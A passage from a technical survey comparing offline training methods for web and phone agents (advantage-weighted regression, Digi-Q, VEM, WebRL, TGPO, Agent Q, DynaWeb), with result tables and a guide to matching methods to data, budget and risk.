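| β | Weight at advantage 0.2 | Weight at advantage 0.7 | Share of total weight on the ten best steps | Effective sample size |
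|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2% | 987 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.1 | 4% | 913 |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 33 | 22% | 174 |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 1,097 | 88% | 13 |
| 0.1, weights capped at 20 | 7.4 | 20 | 11% | 317 |

At a temperature of β = 0.5, advantage-weighted fine-tuning is close to plain behavior cloning. At β = 0.1, it is close to training on ten steps, which may come from only two or three runs. If the evaluator wrongly passed one of those runs, several of the most heavily weighted steps are mistakes. The usable range in between is narrow and shifts with the distribution of the advantages, so a temperature that worked on one set of recordings may fail on the next.

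Park, Frans and colleagues measured the resulting overfitting in a simulated maze with 100,000 recorded steps (*Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, 2024). At β = 1/3, a large gap opened between AWR's training loss and its held-out loss. The maze subtracts one point for every step, so advantages there can be much larger than 1. The effect would be milder at that temperature for a browser agent with rewards of 0 and 1, since no weight could exceed about 20.

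The usual fix is to cap the weights, as *ALOE* does. In the table, the cap raises the effective sample size from 13 to 317, but it also reduces the ten best steps to 11% of the total weight, which removes much of the preference for them. Sampling heavily weighted steps more often, as *Learning to Fold* does, adds no information because it repeats the same few steps.

*π∗0.6* (2025), another robot method, avoids the trade-off by training on all the data with equal weights and giving the policy an extra input that marks each action's advantage as high or low. The policy thus learns from ordinary steps as well as exceptional ones.

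One can check a browser agent for this overfitting by plotting the weighted loss on held-out complete runs during training. If that loss starts to rise while the training loss is still falling, the temperature is too low for the amount of data. Holding out individual steps instead would hide the overfitting, because neighboring steps of a run look alike.

### Bad actions never get a push downward

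Because exp(A/β) is positive for every A, training pushes the policy toward every recorded action, including those that ruined a run. On the mouse page, the probability of clicking the first result fell from 70% to 45% at β = 0.5, but only because sorting had a larger weight and the two probabilities had to add up to the same total. If the click had been the only recorded action on that page, its probability would have risen toward 100%. Park and colleagues note that with limited data and a flexible network, AWR can in theory memorize every recorded action and end up as unweighted cloning.

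Language models write an action as a series of tokens, so training on a failed `click [14]` also makes the word `click` more likely, on this page and on similar ones. A useless action that appears often in the recordings can also become more likely, because its many small advantage weights add up. One way to check is to measure how much training raises the probability of the recorded steps with the lowest advantages. If it rises about as much as the probability of the other steps, the weights are not separating good steps from bad.

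Giving bad actions negative weights is risky offline, though online methods do it. For a recorded action a with weight w, training changes the score that the model assigns to a in proportion to w · (1 − π(a|s)). With a positive weight, the push fades as the action becomes certain, but with a negative weight it grows as the action becomes rare and approaches its full strength as the probability nears zero, so the loss has no minimum. The probability that the bad action loses moves to other actions, which may include invalid commands, and the recordings don't determine which.

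*CounterAlign* (2026) defends exponential weights on these grounds. A negative weight can push the policy away from an action the data covers and toward behavior it does not. During live training, the agent's next runs expose this drift and training can correct it, but fixed recordings provide no new runs to expose it. DigiRL's threshold is a compromise that gives bad steps a weight of exactly 0, so they push the policy neither toward those actions nor away from them.

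### The comparison in simulated control

Park and colleagues asked whether offline methods fall short because their value functions are poor or because the step from value function to policy doesn't make full use of the value function. They trained value functions, extracted policies from each in three ways, and varied the amount of data for each stage. The results cover 15,488 training runs on simulated robots and mazes.

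The alternative to AWR that did best is a constrained policy gradient, which adjusts the policy's action in the direction that raises Q and adds a cloning term to keep the action close to the recorded ones. The remaining method trains a plain clone, samples several actions from it at each step, and takes the one with the highest Q. The table gives average scores with one way of learning values, implicit Q-learning. Scores are comparable only within a row.

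| Task | AWR | Constrained policy gradient | Best of several samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, any goal | 51 | 58 | 58 |
| Maze, single goal | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| Kitchen robot arm | 80 | 86 | 75 |
| Hopping robot | 53 | 52 | 43 |
| Walking robot | 73 | 81 | 68 |
| Walking robot, exploratory data | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| Running robot, exploratory data | 71 | 101 | 77 |
| Robot arm controlled from images | 23 | 20 | 14 |

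The comparison covered 16 settings, counting a second way of learning values for each task. The policy gradient matched or beat AWR in 15 of them, where a score within 5% of the best counts as a match. It led by 30 to 99 points in the four settings with exploratory data, recorded by agents that wandered without a task, and by a median of 5 points in the other 12.

At every temperature in the maze with arbitrary goals, AWR improved when the policy had more data to copy but hardly improved when only the value function had more. With a suitable setting, the policy gradient produced a better policy when the value function improved. Park and colleagues conclude that practitioners should not use weighted cloning at all.

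That advice does not carry over directly to language-model agents. The policy gradient depends on how Q changes when an action changes slightly, which makes sense for the force on a robot's joint but not for a choice between `click [14]` and `click [15]`. Park and colleagues tested only continuous actions and say their conclusion may not apply to discrete ones. A language model can directly use only one of their two alternatives, sampling, which has a much weaker record against AWR than the policy gradient does. Sampling scored higher than AWR in nine settings, lower in six, and the same in one.

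AWR's policy in these experiments was also a bell curve around a single action. If some recorded robots passed an obstacle on the left and others on the right, such a policy can end up aiming between the two. A language model can instead give each of two buttons a probability of 50%. The networks in the experiments were also small and untrained at the start, and they learned from 100,000 to 10 million steps, whereas a browser agent may have a pretrained model and a few thousand steps.

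Park and colleagues' explanations for AWR's weakness apply to web and phone agents better than the scores do. A few steps can get most of the weight, weights are always positive, and screens can be unique whether or not actions are continuous. A large model can also memorize its training data more easily than the small networks in this comparison.

### Screens that the recordings never reach

Choosing perfectly among the recorded actions still gives an agent no information about screens that no run visited. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that distribution shift can make a cloned policy's errors compound even if every recorded action was optimal.

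Park and colleagues trained a policy offline with AWR on six simulated tasks, then continued training it live. Throughout, they measured the error between its actions and an expert's on the training states, on held-out recorded states, and on the states the policy itself visited. In many tasks, live training reduced the error only on the visited states. The error on those states was also the best predictor of the score. The policies had apparently already learned about as much as they could on familiar states, and they failed mostly on unfamiliar ones.

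Weights cannot fix this because they act only on recorded screens, but the choice of recordings can. Park and colleagues made datasets by adding different amounts of noise to an expert's actions. Noisier data contained worse actions but covered more states, and offline training generally did better with it. This is a reason to keep browser-agent runs that take detours and recover from them, even if a cleaner dataset would look better. However, the result comes from simulated mazes and a robotic hand, where random deviations do little harm and most can be corrected, while a random click in an online shop may place an order.

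They also tested two techniques for improving a policy during use. One shifts each action slightly in the direction that raises its Q-value. The other continues to train the policy on the states it encounters, with the value function fixed. Both outperformed the unchanged policy on many of the eight tasks, often by wide margins. Neither technique applies directly to text, but a language-model agent can sample several actions at each screen and take the one with the highest Q-value. This requires extra computation at every step.

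A team can check how far an agent strays from the recordings by running it on about 50 tasks and finding the first screen in each failed run that resembles nothing in them. Better weights or value estimates may help if most failures begin before that screen, but if most begin after it, the team needs different recordings or live practice.

### One Q-function, three ways to use it

*Digi-Q* is the most direct test on a language-model agent. Bai and colleagues trained one Q-function on recorded phone runs and used it to train policies in three ways, so differences in the value estimates could not affect the comparison.

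AWR and REINFORCE both learned from the recorded action on each screen. REINFORCE multiplies the log-probability of an action by its raw advantage, so training lowers the probability of actions with a negative advantage. The third method, which Digi-Q uses, has the starting agent propose 16 actions for each recorded screen and trains the policy to copy the one with the highest Q if it beats the average action. The table gives success rates on the shopping test tasks and the KL divergence from the recorded behavior.

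| Policy | Success rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior policy | 25.0% | 0 |
| AWR | 19.4% ± 1.3 | 2.84 |
| REINFORCE | 37.5% ± 4.7 | 7.15 |
| Best of 16 | 58.0% ± 2.1 | 3.28 |

AWR solved about five fewer of the 96 tasks than the behavior policy, which is within the sampling error, so the fairest reading is that AWR changed nothing. It trailed the best-of-16 policy by 38.6 points, which is far outside the sampling error. When Bai and colleagues raised the number of candidates from 1 to 4, 8 and 16, success rose each time. This supports the idea that having one recorded action per screen is a serious restriction, and that a Q-function can ease it without new runs. REINFORCE made progress but moved farthest from the recorded behavior and had the largest spread, which fits the warning about negative weights.

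Bai and colleagues attribute AWR's result to its conservatism. The measured divergences only weakly support that explanation, because AWR's policy diverged from the recordings nearly as much as the best-of-16 policy did but didn't improve.

AWR's score is also hard to reconcile with other results on the same tasks. Filtered cloning reached 43.8% and offline DigiRL 47.6%, while AWR scored 24 points below filtered cloning. A working version of AWR should come close to filtered cloning, at least when it uses a low temperature and final outcomes.

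Poor tuning may explain much of this. Because the raw advantages were very small, Bai and colleagues gave REINFORCE 120 passes through the data and the other two methods 30. Small advantages affect AWR as well. If nearly all of them lay within 0.02 of zero, nearly all the weights at β = 1 would lie between 0.98 and 1.02, and AWR would in effect clone an agent that succeeds a quarter of the time. Spreading the weights from 0.37 to 2.7 would take a β of about 0.02. An advantage threshold of 0.05, which the researchers use for shopping tasks, would discard nearly every step. Their description of the comparison does not give the β they used.

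The labels may matter too. Filtered cloning uses each run's outcome directly, whereas AWR with a Q-function can give a large weight to a step from a failed run if the Q-function rates it highly, and any error in Q then enters the policy. A fairer test would tune AWR's temperature on separate tasks and add a version that learns only from successful runs. Without that test, the 19.4% is good evidence that AWR can fail badly with a reasonable Q-function, but not that it usually does.

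### The case for AWR

AWR's appeal has always been its reliability. Both of its training steps are supervised, and neither has a target that changes as the other learns. Peng and colleagues tested it unchanged on fixed datasets, where it performed about as well as BCQ and BEAR, two considerably more complex methods designed for offline use. Standard Q-function methods did poorly on the same data, often worse than plain behavior cloning. Kozakowski and colleagues, who set out to fix AWR's weaknesses, also describe it as easier to tune and debug than its competitors and stable when it learns from recordings alone.

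To reweight recorded actions, a team that already fine-tunes language models adds a small value network and one number per recorded step. If the value estimates are useless, the weights become random or nearly equal, and a moderate temperature keeps the result close to plain cloning. Methods that choose among unrecorded actions depend more on the quality of the Q-function. In *Digi-Q*, the best-of-16 policy fell from 58.0% to 31.9% when the Q-function read the screen through an off-the-shelf model not prepared for the task.

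Applied results seldom isolate AWR's contribution. The robot policy in *Learning to Fold* won the online round of its competition and came second in the offline round. But *Learning to Fold* also changed how it sampled demonstrations, so that garments the robot often failed to fold appeared more frequently in training. Its placings therefore reflect the whole system.

Restricting an agent to recorded actions can be useful. With exact advantages, AWR moves probability only from worse recorded actions to better ones, so on every screen the new policy's choice is on average at least as good as the old one's. Estimated advantages weaken that guarantee, but the new policy still resembles behavior the team can inspect. Hu and colleagues recommend offline methods and rule-based checks for high-risk or irreversible workflows before any live use. An agent trained on recordings of experienced staff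 processing refunds will mostly take the steps they took. It may never find a faster route through a menu that nobody opened, but a company that cannot undo a wrong payment may accept that.

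## Other ways to learn from the same recorded runs

AWR only raises the probability of recorded actions on recorded screens. Other methods relax these limits by scoring unrecorded actions, lowering the probability of bad actions, or running the agent on simulated pages. Each needs something the recordings don't provide, such as a second large model, repeated runs of every task, or a live site. Filtered behavior cloning needs none of this, so it is the baseline these methods should beat.

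### Digi-Q: ranking sixteen actions with a Q-function

Digi-Q learns from runs that the AutoUI agent recorded, including failed ones, and doesn't interact with a phone during training. Bai and colleagues train it in four steps.

1. **Teach a model to notice what an action does.** For each recorded step, the software compares the screenshots before and after the action. If the pixels differ by more than a set threshold, the step gets the label 1, and otherwise 0. The team fine-tunes LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, to predict this label from the earlier screenshot and the action, then freezes it.
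2. **Train the Q-function.** A small network on top of the frozen model takes in the model's internal representation of its yes-or-no answer. It learns by temporal-difference learning, which trains a prediction on a later prediction. The target for Q(s, a) is the step's reward plus the discounted V of the next screen. The target for V(s) is the average Q of the actions the agent itself would take on that screen.
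3. **Collect alternatives.** AutoUI proposes 64 actions for every recorded screen, and the team stores them.
4. **Copy the best of 16.** On each screen, the policy learns to reproduce the candidate with the highest Q, provided it beats V by a margin (0.05 on shopping tasks).

The sixteen candidates are needed only in training. The finished agent writes one action per step, like any other.

The Q-function depends on the first step. Without it, LLaVA-1.5 often gave wrong answers to questions such as whether a click would lead to a new page on ebay.com. If the features contain little information about the action, Q turns into V, all sixteen candidates get nearly the same score, and picking the best one is close to picking at random.

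The table gives success rates from the 2025 tests, on 96 tasks per row.

| Tasks | Filtered cloning | DigiRL, offline | Digi-Q, offline | DigiRL, with live runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, training | 51.0% | 53.5% | 61.5% | 63.5% |
| General, test | 54.5% | 59.0% | 71.2% | 74.5% |
| Shopping, training | 37.2% | 43.1% | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| Shopping, test | 43.8% | 47.6% | 58.0% | 57.3% |

Digi-Q beat filtered cloning by 14 points on average and offline DigiRL by 10. Both leads are larger than the sampling error for the four groups together, which is about 7 points. Digi-Q also came within a point, on average, of the DigiRL agent that had practised live. Digi-Q's gain over filtered cloning is the largest that any method in this comparison got from recordings alone, and more than three times what DigiRL's offline phase added. However, Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the runs in both training and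 testing. In the 2024 experiment, DigiRL's one clear offline lead nearly disappeared when humans judged the runs, so Digi-Q's lead also needs to be checked by human judges.

The ablations on the shopping test tasks show how fragile the result is.

| Version of Digi-Q | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 58.0% |
| With the image and text encoders that DigiRL uses | 47.6% |
| Q trained on final outcomes instead of later predictions | 37.5% |
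| With LLaVA-1.5 as it comes, without the first step | 31.9% |

Filtered cloning, which uses no Q-function, scored 43.8% on these tasks, higher than two of the three altered versions. Training a Q-function without one of these parts can easily give worse results than this simpler baseline.

Bai and colleagues also used temporal-difference learning to train a whole model with three billion parameters. They measured how often the sign of its advantages agreed with human judgments on 483 screens. Agreement was much lower than with the small network for the same amount of computation, and beyond a certain point more training reduced it. By their figures, training only the small network takes about a sixtieth as much computation per example. Digi-Q outperformed offline DigiRL at every dataset size they tried, down to 256 runs.

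The method's screen-change label is a crude measure of whether an action was useful, since an advertisement that loads by itself changes many pixels and ticking a checkbox changes few. The Q-function can also overrate actions that no run tried. Reading the highest- and lowest-ranked candidate actions on about 50 screens before training the policy should reveal both problems.

### VEM: a stronger model's opinion of each step

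Digi-Q needs outcomes, but many archives contain human demonstrations with no reliable outcome and hardly any failures. *VEM* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the outcomes with labels from a stronger model. GPT-4o received each recorded run in full, including screenshots, and labelled every step as good or poor. Its labels agreed with human ones 90% of the time. The training set had 9,580 steps from 996 Android in the Wild runs, and GPT-4o labelled a third of the steps as poor.

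The team then fine-tuned Qwen2-VL, an open vision-language model, to predict these marks, and froze it for use as a judge. AutoUI proposed its own actions for recorded screens and learned to propose ones that the judge scored highly. It was trained with PPO (proximal policy optimization), which adjusts a policy in small steps toward higher rewards. The agent never carried out its proposals, so the method needs no next screens either. Training the judge took 12 hours on eight A100 GPUs, and training the agent took less than 8 hours on one.

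The judge is the weak part. GPT-4o had marked 72.5% of the general test steps as good, and the judge agreed with GPT-4o's labels on 71% of the steps, slightly less than if it had approved every one. The published precision and recall imply that it approved about half of the poor steps on general tasks and about a third on shopping tasks. PPO trains the agent toward whatever the judge scores highly, including actions it scores highly by mistake, and no live run corrects those mistakes. Zheng and colleagues prove a bound on how far the agent can fall short of the best policy, but it holds only if the agent keeps to actions that the recordings cover, and the agent is allowed to propose its own actions precisely so that it can go beyond them.

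Every agent went through two tests. The first measured how often the agent's choice matched the recorded human action, and how often every choice in a run matched. The second ran the agent on a live phone, with GPT-4o as the evaluator. The table shows results for the general tasks.

| Agent | Steps matched | Whole runs matched | Live tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoUI | 83.3% | 20% | 17 of 59 |
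| SeeClick | 83.3% | 26% | 15 of 59 |
| CogAgent | 73.7% | 16% | 23 of 59 |
| DigiRL, offline | 80.0% | 21% | 23 of 59 |
| DigiRL, with live runs | 83.3% | 23% | 23 of 59 |
| VEM | 82.6% | 28% | 25 of 59 |

VEM completed eight more live tasks than AutoUI, the agent it started from, and two more than DigiRL. On 35 shopping tasks, VEM, offline DigiRL and CogAgent each completed five, and DigiRL with live runs completed four. With so few tasks, the lead over DigiRL could easily be chance, and even the lead over AutoUI is within sampling error if we treat the two scores as separate samples. The comparison did not include filtered cloning. The shopping scores are far below those in Bai and colleagues' tests, partly because Zheng and colleagues stopped every run after 10 steps, while the earlier tests allowed 20.

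### Rewards for matching the recorded action

The two tests in the VEM table rank the agents differently. CogAgent matched the fewest recorded steps but completed as many live tasks as DigiRL. SeeClick matched the second-most whole runs but completed the fewest live tasks. The whole-run score adds little information because it mostly follows from the step score. A general test run has 7.8 steps on average, and an agent that matches each step 83% of the time would match the whole run about 24% of the time, close to what the agents scored.

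UI-R1 and GUI-R1, two systems from 2025, use agreement with the recording as the training reward. The model writes several answers for each recorded screen, and a set of rules scores each answer on its format, its type of action and, for a click, whether it lands on the recorded target. GRPO then trains the model on these scores. The method doesn't need a value network, an evaluator model or a live site, and it lowers the probability of bad answers, which AWR can't do directly.

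However, this method treats any answer that differs from the recording as bad. In the mouse example, an agent gets no reward for setting the price filter and the full reward for repeating a lucky click on the first result. The recordings therefore have to be good, and the agent can't learn to do better than them, which fits Gan and colleagues' failure to improve a fine-tuned model this way.

The reward makes more sense for teaching a model to locate items on a screen. "Press the blue Save button" has one right target, so any answer that misses it is wrong. Choosing the next action requires a reward that gives credit to other workable actions, as VEM's judge and Digi-Q's Q-function are meant to do.

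### WebRL's squared loss

WebRL, the live method that did best in the website comparison, has a loss function that works on stored runs too. Qi and colleagues minimize

loss = average over stored steps of (β · log(π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)) − A(s, a))².

Here π_ref is the reference policy, a copy of the model from before the current round of training. The loss for a step is zero when π(a|s) equals π_ref(a|s) · exp(A/β). AWR has the same target, with the behavior policy in place of π_ref, but approaches it by giving recorded actions more or less weight. The squared loss instead sets a target probability for each recorded action and raises or lowers the action's probability toward that target.

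For example, suppose the reference is the recorded behavior in the ten mouse runs and β = 0.5. The target for clicking the first result is 70% × 0.73 = 51%, and the target for sorting is 30% × 2.08 = 62%. These add up to more than 100%, so the policy cannot match both. (The derivation assumes a version of V that makes the targets add up to 100%, but WebRL's value network estimates the ordinary chance of success.) The loss is lowest at about 48% clicking and 52% sorting, close to AWR's 45% and 55%.

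Suppose the records for this page contain only the poor click, and the value network still estimates its advantage at −0.16. AWR raises the click's probability toward 100%. The squared loss lowers it from 70% to 51% and stops there, whereas REINFORCE would keep lowering it without limit. The recordings still don't determine which other actions gain the lost probability.

Qi and colleagues tested WebRL's squared loss by replacing it with REINFORCE and changing nothing else. WebRL did consistently better with the squared loss. When they also stopped the agent from training on old successful runs, the REINFORCE agent quickly overfitted to the newest data and fell below its starting score, while the squared-loss agent's score declined more slowly. At β = 0.01, the agent overfitted with or without old runs. At β = 1 and above, it learned too little from new runs alone but did well when it also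 trained on old successes.

WebRL also compared the squared loss with an AWR-style loss, and the squared loss did better. The comparison favors the squared loss, though, because it was trained on both new and old runs and the AWR-style loss only on new ones. WebRL's full procedure scales well to a larger model, raising the number of WebArena-Lite tasks solved, out of 165, from 38 to 81 for Llama-3.1-70B and from 34 to 70 for the 8B version.

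All of this evidence comes from live training, but one experiment hints at what would happen on a fixed archive. WebRL normally keeps only the successful old runs. When Qi and colleagues kept the failed ones as well, learning became slower and more erratic. They explain that the advantage of an old step depends on how its run ended, so correct steps in failed runs get negative advantages and the loss lowers their probability. Since an archive consists entirely of old runs, a team that wants to use the squared loss offline should estimate advantages from merged pages, or from a value network trained on many runs, so that correct steps don't get negative advantages just because their run failed.

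Besides the recorded runs, the method needs a value network, as in AWR, and the reference policy's probability for each recorded action. Computing these probabilities takes a single pass of the model over the data.

### Pairs of better and worse actions

Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the value network and learns from comparisons. It takes a better and a worse action for the same screen and minimizes

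loss = −log σ(β · Δ),

where σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Δ is log(π/π_ref) for the better action minus the same quantity for the worse one. The loss is 0.69 at the start, when Δ is 0, and falls as the model comes to favor the better action more strongly than the reference policy does. Recordings seldom contain two actions for the same screen, so the work lies in finding the pairs.

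**TGPO.** Chen and colleagues get their pairs from the trees they build by merging equivalent pages from several runs of one task. Wherever two recorded actions branch off from the same page, TGPO gives each a reward with four parts:

- +1 if the action has a valid format
- +1 if a vision-language model confirms that the page changed as intended
- −1 if the action leads back to a page the run has already visited
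- a progress score multiplied by a factor α between 2 and 5

The progress score is the length of the shortest successful route divided by the length of the shortest successful route through the page in question. If the shortest route takes four steps, a click on that route scores 4/4 = 1, and a click that adds two steps scores 4/6, or 0.67. With α = 3, the direct click earns one point more, which equals the penalty for going in a circle.

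The action with the higher reward becomes the preferred one in the pair. TGPO also multiplies each pair's loss by the difference between the two rewards, divided by the standard deviation of the rewards on that page, so that important decisions count more. This weighting can't work on pages with only two recorded actions. The standard deviation of two numbers is always half the difference between them, so the weight is always 2 (or 1.4 with the sample formula), however far apart the rewards are. The weight can vary only on pages with at least three different actions.

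| Training | Online-Mind2Web, 300 tasks | Taobao, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 36.7% |
| Supervised | 31.8% | 70.3% |
| DPO on pairs from the tree | 34.0% | 72.1% |
| KTO on step labels from the tree | 34.4% | 77.6% |
| TGPO | 38.4% | 78.6% |

The left column shows results for Qwen3-14B and the right column for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The supervised agents are the closest comparison here to filtered cloning. TGPO completed about 20 more of the 300 tasks than the supervised agent, and four more of the 50. The lead on the 300 tasks is 6.6 points, but the interval for separate samples would be 7.6 points either way, so a larger test is needed to confirm it. TGPO's agent also took about one step fewer per task in both tests.

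TGPO beat KTO by 12 tasks on the first set and by half a task on the second, so most of the benefit on the shop came from the merged labels. TGPO needs several runs of each task that pass through the same pages. If the runs share only the start page, it has almost nothing to compare.

*Agent Q* (2024) trains a web agent on preference pairs in two ways, but only the simpler one works on recorded runs. That method pairs a successful run with a failed run of the same task and applies DPO to the whole runs. On WebShop, the starting model completed 28.6% of the tasks, compared with 31.3% after filtered cloning on its own successful runs and 40.6% after DPO. The team suspects that cloning added so little because the model had already trained on WebShop demonstrations.

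Training only on the newest runs gave unstable results, and sampling from a store of all the runs worked better. The team also saved the probability of each action when the agent took it, which made a separate reference model unnecessary. WebRL's loss can use that probability too, so it is worth storing with every step.

Pairing a successful run with a failed run of the same task leaves out most tasks. With three attempts per task and a success rate of 12.5%, as in DigiRL's general recordings, only about a third of the tasks would have both. Whole-run pairs also don't show which step made the difference. The DPO-trained agent nearly always chose from the first page of search results and ignored the button for the next page. The best of eight attempts by an agent did better than the DPO-trained agent's single attempt.

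To find better pairs, the Agent Q team turned to live search. The method is Monte Carlo tree search, which works as follows on a website:

1. Start from the first page and follow the branch that looks most promising, with a bonus for branches that the agent has seldom tried.
2. At the end of that branch, have the model propose several different actions.
3. Continue from there with the current policy until the run ends.
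4. Pass the result back to every page along the way, so that each action has an average outcome.

A language model also ranks the proposed actions on each page. The final score combines this ranking with the average outcome, and DPO trains on pairs of actions whose scores clearly differ. On OpenTable, where booking a restaurant takes 13.9 steps on average, Llama-3-70B's success rate rose from 18.6% to 81.7% after one day of autonomous data collection.

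That day of collection is live interaction, and a search needs a lot of it. Trying five actions at each of 14 steps and playing each one to the end takes 70 runs for one task. If the site can't return to an earlier page, every run has to start from the beginning, for about 980 live steps in total. The real search takes fewer because it makes most of its attempts on promising branches, but an archive can't supply any of them. On a booking site, a task counts as complete only when the agent has clicked the button that completes the reservation, so practice runs can book real tables unless the team blocks that click.

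### DynaWeb: practising on simulated pages

Recorded runs can also be used to train a simulator, where an agent can practice without the live site. For DynaWeb, Ding and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-oss-120b, an open model with about 120 billion parameters, to predict what a web page looks like after an action. Consecutive pages are often nearly identical, so the model learns to describe only what changes and then applies the change to the current page's accessibility tree. The training data are recorded steps from NNetNav, an existing set of web runs, and GPT-oss-120b wrote the descriptions of the changes before it was fine-tuned.

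The agent, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model already fine-tuned on the NNetNav runs, then trains on predicted pages. Each simulated run starts on a page drawn at random from the recordings, sometimes from the middle of a task, and lasts at most five steps. A model judges whether the run completed the task. The agent learns through GSPO, a relative of GRPO that compares whole runs, and half of its training runs are real expert recordings.

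The simulator was more accurate on small changes than on new pages. When an action changed only part of the page, the prediction matched the recorded change 97% of the time. About 36% of actions led to a different page, and GPT-5 judged 12% of those predictions completely wrong, or about 4% of all steps. If errors were independent, a completely wrong page would appear in about 20% of five-step practice runs, more than a third of ten-step runs and nearly 60% of twenty-step runs. The true shares are probably higher, because each prediction builds on earlier predicted pages. In the team's tests, agents did best when practice runs lasted four or five steps.

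Short practice runs limit what the agent can learn about long tasks. DynaWeb's agent did worse than the baselines on ArXiv and GitHub, two of the live sites in WebVoyager. Ding and colleagues attribute this to longer tasks with many possible actions.

Simulator errors also affect the reward. The judge looks at pages that the simulator generated, so if the simulator wrongly shows an order confirmation after the agent presses the wrong button, the agent gets a reward for pressing it. Agents trained only on simulated runs did worse than the supervised agent they started from. Agents trained on a mix with about 40% real recordings did much better, and raising that share further helped little.

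Much of the training data is real recordings, so some of the gain could come from cloning them. Ding and colleagues separated this effect from the simulator's by repeating the training with GPT-oss-120b as the simulator, without fine-tuning it on web pages, and keeping everything else the same. The starting agent's WebVoyager score is the average of its scores on the 13 live sites, which range from 0% on Google Search to 56.8% on Cambridge Dictionary.

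| Agent | WebArena | WebVoyager |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised starting agent | 15.8% | 28.5% |
| Trained with the untuned simulator | 20.9% | 28.6% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator | 31.0% | 35.4% |

The fine-tuned simulator added 10 points on WebArena and 7 on live sites. The expert recordings and the untuned simulator together added 5 points on WebArena and nothing on live sites. Good predictions therefore account for most of the gain. These scores are safer to compare with each other than with DynaWeb's published baselines, some of which seem to come from a different set of tasks.

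DynaWeb needs complete runs, not archives of selected steps, because its simulator learns from pairs of consecutive pages. It also needs enough hardware to fine-tune and run a model fifteen times the size of the agent. Nobody has compared it with filtered cloning of fresh live runs, which takes far less computation where a safe copy of the site exists.

### Matching a method to the data, the budget and the risk

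Before trying any other method, a team should clone the successful runs and measure the result live. The smaller the expected gain over cloning, the more test tasks the team will need to detect it. For an 80% chance of detecting a 14-point lead, like Digi-Q's, it needs about 190 tasks per agent. For a 4-point lead, about what advantage weighting has shown, it needs about 2,500. A team that can run only a hundred test tasks can't tell whether advantage weighting helped, and would do better to work on labels or collect new runs.

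In the table, "cloning" means filtered cloning unless the entry says otherwise. None of the leads comes from more than two or three experiments.

| Data and access | Method to try after filtered cloning | Extra cost | Risk | Lead so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs only | None until there are failures, labels or live access | None | Copies the habits of whoever made the recordings | The baseline |
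| Successes and failures, small budget | AWR, or DigiRL's step filter | A small value network | Low; a poor setting usually gives plain cloning | About 4 points |
| Successes and failures, and an agent that sometimes proposes better actions | Digi-Q | A fine-tuned model for the features, a Q-function, stored candidates | A poor Q-function can do worse than cloning | 14 points on phones |
| Demonstrations without outcomes | VEM | A strong model to label steps, a day of GPU time | The agent learns the judge's mistakes | No comparison with cloning; 8 of 59 tasks over the starting agent |
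| Several runs of each task through the same pages | TGPO | Merging pages, a model to check each step | Wrongly merged pages produce wrong pairs | 7 and 8 points over supervised training |
| A copy of the site that resets | Cloning of fresh successes, then WebRL | Thousands of live runs and an evaluator | Low on a copy | WebRL: 32 of 165 tasks, with about eight times the data |
| A live site where mistakes are cheap | Agent Q's search | At least a day of live search | Real bookings, messages or blocked accounts | 9 points on a simulated shop, before adding search |
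| Many complete runs, no safe live access, large computers | DynaWeb | A fine-tuned simulator of about 120 billion parameters | The agent learns tricks that work only in the simulator | 7 points over supervised training on live sites |
| Payments, deletions or other irreversible actions | AWR at a moderate temperature, with a person approving risky steps | Staff time | Lowest, because the agent stays close to recorded behavior | About 4 points |
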